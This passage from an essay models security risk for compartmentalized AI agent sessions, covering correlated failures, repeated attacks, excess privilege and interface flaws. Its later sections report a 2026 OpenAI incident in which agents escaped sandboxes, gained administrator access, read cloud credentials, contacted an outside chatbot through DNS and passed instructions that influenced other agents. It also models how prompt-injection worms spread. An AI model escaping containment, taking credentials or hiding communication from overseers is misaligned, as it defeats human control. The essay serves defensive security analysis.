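Indirect routes matter even if the research session has no mail login. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of reaching each of the other compartments directly, and anyone who controls the mailbox can reset the other passwords. The attacker can then reach the bank account or the code either directly or through the mailbox, so the chance of reaching each is almost 2%. This raises expected damage from 0.10 to 0.13.

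The graph shows only what the rules permit, so the chance of a boundary flaw needs a separate estimate. The graph also quickly becomes too large to estimate one pair at a time, since 50 sessions have 2,450 ordered pairs. Starting with whatever many sessions share is more practical. If 50 sessions share one memory, for example, each is only a step or two from all the others. Jing and colleagues cite research in which the network's structure, its routing rules and shared memory determined how fast a compromise spread among agents.

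Expected damage also depends on what an agent may do in the compartment it reaches. CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, describes an agent whose permissions specified which service it could call but not whose reservation it could change. Giving each compartment a single value hides such differences in permissions. If the research session has a login that can make payments from the bank account, expected damage is 0.05 × (1 + 49) = 2.5. If the login can only show statements, and leaking them would do 5 points of damage, expected damage is 0.05 × (1 + 5) = 0.3. CoSAI also recommends that an agent delegating work always pass on less authority than it has.

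### Compartments that fail together

The example assumes that compartments fail independently, but they may all be virtual machines on one computer. Suppose an attacker has taken over the research session and each of the other three boundaries has a 1% chance of failing. If the boundaries fail independently, the chance of the attacker getting through all three is one in a million. If all three fail only through the same hypervisor flaw, the chance is 1%.

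Expected damage is about 0.10 in both cases because an average does not depend on whether losses happen together. But total loss is 10,000 times as likely with the shared flaw. Someone who could cope with losing the code, but not with losing everything at once, should therefore estimate the chance of total loss as well as the expected damage.

This matters in practice because De Gregorio traced 80% of Qubes' bulletins to outside components such as Xen and processors, which all of a user's qubes share. The formula can include the host as another compartment, with no value of its own and an *r* of 1 to every other compartment. If an attacker has a 0.1% chance of breaching the host directly, expected damage roughly doubles to 0.20.

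Agent sessions may also fail together because they use the same model. Hidden instructions that work on one session will probably work on others like it, even if they run on different computers.

If several compartments are open to attack, the formula can count the same loss twice. For example, if two sessions each have a 50% chance of a breach that exposes the mail, the formula gives a 100% chance that the mail is exposed. If the breaches are independent, the real chance is 75%. The error is small when the chances are small.

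### Repeated attempts and patient attackers

A 5% risk for one session adds up over many. If sessions are independent, the chance of at least one breach in *n* sessions is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

This is 64% for 20 sessions. The same reasoning applies to boundaries. An attacker with 100 independent ways to attack each boundary, each with a 1% chance of success, has a 63% chance of getting through a given boundary. Expected damage with separation then rises from 0.10 to 3.2 points, not far below the 5 points for a single shared session.

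Whether attempts are independent depends on the kind of attack. Single attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded 0.1% of the time, so the formula predicts a 9.5% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts, whereas Anthropic measured 5–6%. Rounding in the 0.1% figure could explain much of the gap. But repeating an attack that relies on a particular hypervisor flaw won't help if the hypervisor doesn't have that flaw.

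Small tests can miss rare failures. The three incidents Anthropic found in its cybersecurity tests involved six of 141,006 runs, according to figures Willison quotes. That is about one run in 23,500, so a developer who tested an agent a thousand times would probably have seen nothing wrong. Four of the six runs affected the same organisation, which suggests they were not independent.

*SoK: Software Compartmentalization*, a 2025 review by Lefeuvre, Dautenhahn and colleagues, covers programs that change their compartments while running, for example to work faster under heavy load. If an attacker can wait for the weakest setting, the program is only as secure as that setting. Even an attacker who can't choose when to attack may corrupt data while the boundaries are strong, and that data may spread once they weaken.

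Agent sessions change in a similar way when users grant permissions during a task. An agent might have a mail login for only ten minutes of an eight-hour session, or about 2% of the time. But a hidden instruction that the agent read earlier may still be in its context when it gets the login. The estimate of *r* should therefore use the most access the agent has at any point in the session, not the average.

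### Measuring excess privilege

These calculations need figures that are hard to get. Whiteley (2026) argues in *The AI escape is a red herring* that the real problem is that people can't tell a good sandbox from a bad one. Researchers have worked on similar problems for much longer in ordinary software, where developers split one program into compartments.

The 2025 review covers 211 research works and 61 programs in use. It leaves out virtual machines and sandboxes around whole applications, so its findings apply most directly to agents with internal boundaries. Developers had chosen the boundaries by hand in nearly all the 61 programs, usually creating no more than two or three compartments. A search of 1,520 widely installed packages for Debian, a version of Linux, found only 56 programs divided in this way.

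One measure of a compartment is its excess privilege, the permissions it has but does not need. Tools can estimate which permissions a program needs through static analysis, which examines the code without running it, or dynamic analysis, which records what the program uses when it runs. Static analysis keeps the program working but may grant too many permissions. Dynamic analysis grants only the permissions it has seen the program use, so a rarely used function may stop working. Lefeuvre, Dautenhahn and colleagues found that researchers had not measured how much excess privilege static analysis leaves.

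One could compare the logins and tools an agent uses in each session with those used in earlier sessions of the same kind. This would work well for an agent that adds up invoices every month, but it would be less reliable for one that does research on the web, where the agent's next step depends on what it has just read.

A simple count of excess access can also mislead. In the worked example, the research session with the forgotten token can reach two things and needs one, so half its access is excess. Weighted by value, the excess is 20 of 21 points, or 95%. The weighted figure is more useful, but someone has to assign the values.

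If static analysis grants a permission that tests never use, some researchers still allow it but report any use of it. A company could do the same with logins its agents have but don't use, though too many reports would cause the same fatigue as permission prompts.

Speed measurements apply less well to agents. Researchers often compare isolation mechanisms by how quickly a program can switch between compartments, a measure the review criticises as too narrow. Switching takes little time compared with a language model's response. For agents, the main drawbacks of compartments have been extra model calls, interruptions and unfinished tasks.

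### Flaws where compartments meet

Even a program with no excess privilege may trust data from another compartment too easily. Lefeuvre, Bădoiu and colleagues looked for such flaws in 25 applications in *Assessing the Impact of Interface Vulnerabilities in Compartmentalized Software* (2022). Their tool treats one compartment as hostile, changes the data it sends to another and checks whether the receiving compartment fails. It found 629 potential flaws at 36 interfaces.

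Developers can sandbox the part of the image program ImageMagick that reads certain documents, because that part often has flaws. But the sandboxed part can still send messages to the main program, which did not properly check them, so an attacker who hijacked the sandbox could change the main program's memory.

The complexity of the data crossing an interface mattered more than the interface's size, which did not predict how many flaws the interface had. Often a handful of data structures accounted for most of an interface's flaws. Some interfaces had no flaws. Fixing flaws often required developers to redesign part of the program instead of adding a few checks.

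The count is a weak measure of everyday risk because it depends on how thoroughly the tool explored each program, and many of the boundaries were researchers' proposals rather than ones in use. But the 2025 review found similar flaws in deployed software. Compartments in OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, had stopped several serious attacks, but researchers had also found ways through its interfaces.

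Several of the flaws that Lefeuvre and colleagues describe have close counterparts in agents.

| Flaw | In ordinary programs | In agents |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked data | A compartment sends more of its memory than intended | An agent includes private text in a message |
| Corrupted data | A compartment uses a damaged object without checking it | A planner uses a false answer from a reader |
| Wrong order | One compartment calls a function before its set-up has finished | Claude Code processed a project's settings before the user had agreed to trust it |
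| Change after a check | Data changes after a compartment has checked it | A user approves a file for sharing, and a confidential file later replaces it |

The finding about complexity should also apply to AI agents. A yes-or-no answer contains one bit of information, a ten-digit account number contains about 33, and a page of ordinary text can contain thousands. But even a short false answer can do harm, so a measure of interface quality also has to include how the receiver uses the data.

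Interface flaws have already appeared in AI products. Willison describes one in ChatGPT, which displays small web applications in isolated frames. Part of the surrounding page accepted messages from those frames without checking who sent them. An attacker could share a link that exposed the private data of any signed-in user who opened it. OpenAI has fixed the flaw.

*The Agent Stayed in the Sandbox. The Command Still Ran* (Miner, 2026) discusses seven write-ups by Pillar Security on coding agents' sandboxes. One problem it covers is that trusted programs act on files an agent has written. A test that checks only whether an agent can escape its sandbox would miss this problem.

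### Whether isolation can hold against capable agents

In these examples an outside attacker hijacks an agent, but in OpenAI's 2026 incident the agents looked for ways out without any attacker involved. In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green discusses the debate that followed, describing himself as mostly a referee between other people's views.

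*The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) described two camps two weeks earlier. Many AI safety researchers see the incident mainly as a failure of alignment, the effort to make models pursue the goals people intend. They expect alignment to become harder as agents learn to hide their reasoning. Security practitioners mostly blame OpenAI for neglecting basic precautions.

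Thomas Ptacek, a security researcher whom Willison quoted in July, holds the second view and thinks a freely available model from 2025, given suitable tools, could have made the same kind of escape. In this view, the incident surprised only people who had assumed OpenAI's sandboxes were better. Alderson writes in *AI safety vs security* of having expected trouble from ordinary users' badly configured sandboxes rather than from the leading laboratories, and suggests that the escapes reveal something about how those companies approach security.

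Green's account of the incident partly supports this side. OpenAI rebuilt the package server without patching a weeks-old flaw in the server's Linux kernel. By July 19, the agents had administrator access to a research cluster and were reading cloud credentials.

Kapoor and Narayanan agree that known methods would have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, but they expect those methods to fall behind more capable agents unless companies invest in new methods. They would put additional money into control before alignment, and would make companies liable for what their agents do.

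Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, endorsed Trail of Bits' conclusion that an off-the-shelf virtual machine cannot contain an agent skilled at finding security flaws, because the virtual machine has too much code to attack. In the worked example, if such an agent has more than a 22% chance of getting through the boundary, strengthening the boundary becomes more urgent than removing the code token.

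One response is to use several boundaries. A forum user named deepy argues that escaping from both gVisor and a hypervisor is much harder than finding a bug in a proxy. If an agent has a 10% chance of getting through each layer, and the layers fail independently, it has a 1% chance of getting through both. The benefit is smaller if one kernel flaw can defeat both layers. An agent may also bypass them through a new channel. According to Green, OpenAI paused training of its latest internal model in September after an agent used the internet's system for looking up site names to contact an outside chatbot.

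Green also worries about agents that stay in their own sandboxes but pass instructions to each other. Willison quotes a passage in which Green compares this to a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next. The messages that OpenAI's agents left on the package server changed what other agents did. Personal agents could influence each other in the same way through email or shared documents. OpenAI has found that models will pass on hidden instructions that copy themselves, though Green had not seen such an attack outside tests.

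How far a worm spreads depends on *R*, the average number of new sessions that each hijacked session hijacks. If *R* is below 1, the expected total, including the first session, is

1 + *R* + *R*² + … = 1 / (1 − *R*)

Suppose each hijacked agent writes to 10 others and 5% of them follow the instructions. *R* is then 0.5, and an attack hijacks two agents on average. If each agent writes to 18 others, *R* is 0.9 and the average rises to 10. At 20 or more recipients, the attack may keep spreading until it runs out of agents or someone stops it. Limiting whom each agent can write to would change these figures, but stronger virtual machines would not.

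Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose* notes that the agents in the OpenAI incident did not copy their weights, the numbers that make up a model, to other computers. They kept running on OpenAI's machines, so staff could presumably have shut them down as a last resort. A shutdown would have stopped further damage but not recovered any data the agents had already sent elsewhere.

Better isolation may also encourage people to take other risks. deepy worries that OpenAI will end its pause once its security improves, without a more convincing answer on alignment. Similarly, ordinary users could give a well-isolated agent the bank login they had previously kept from it.
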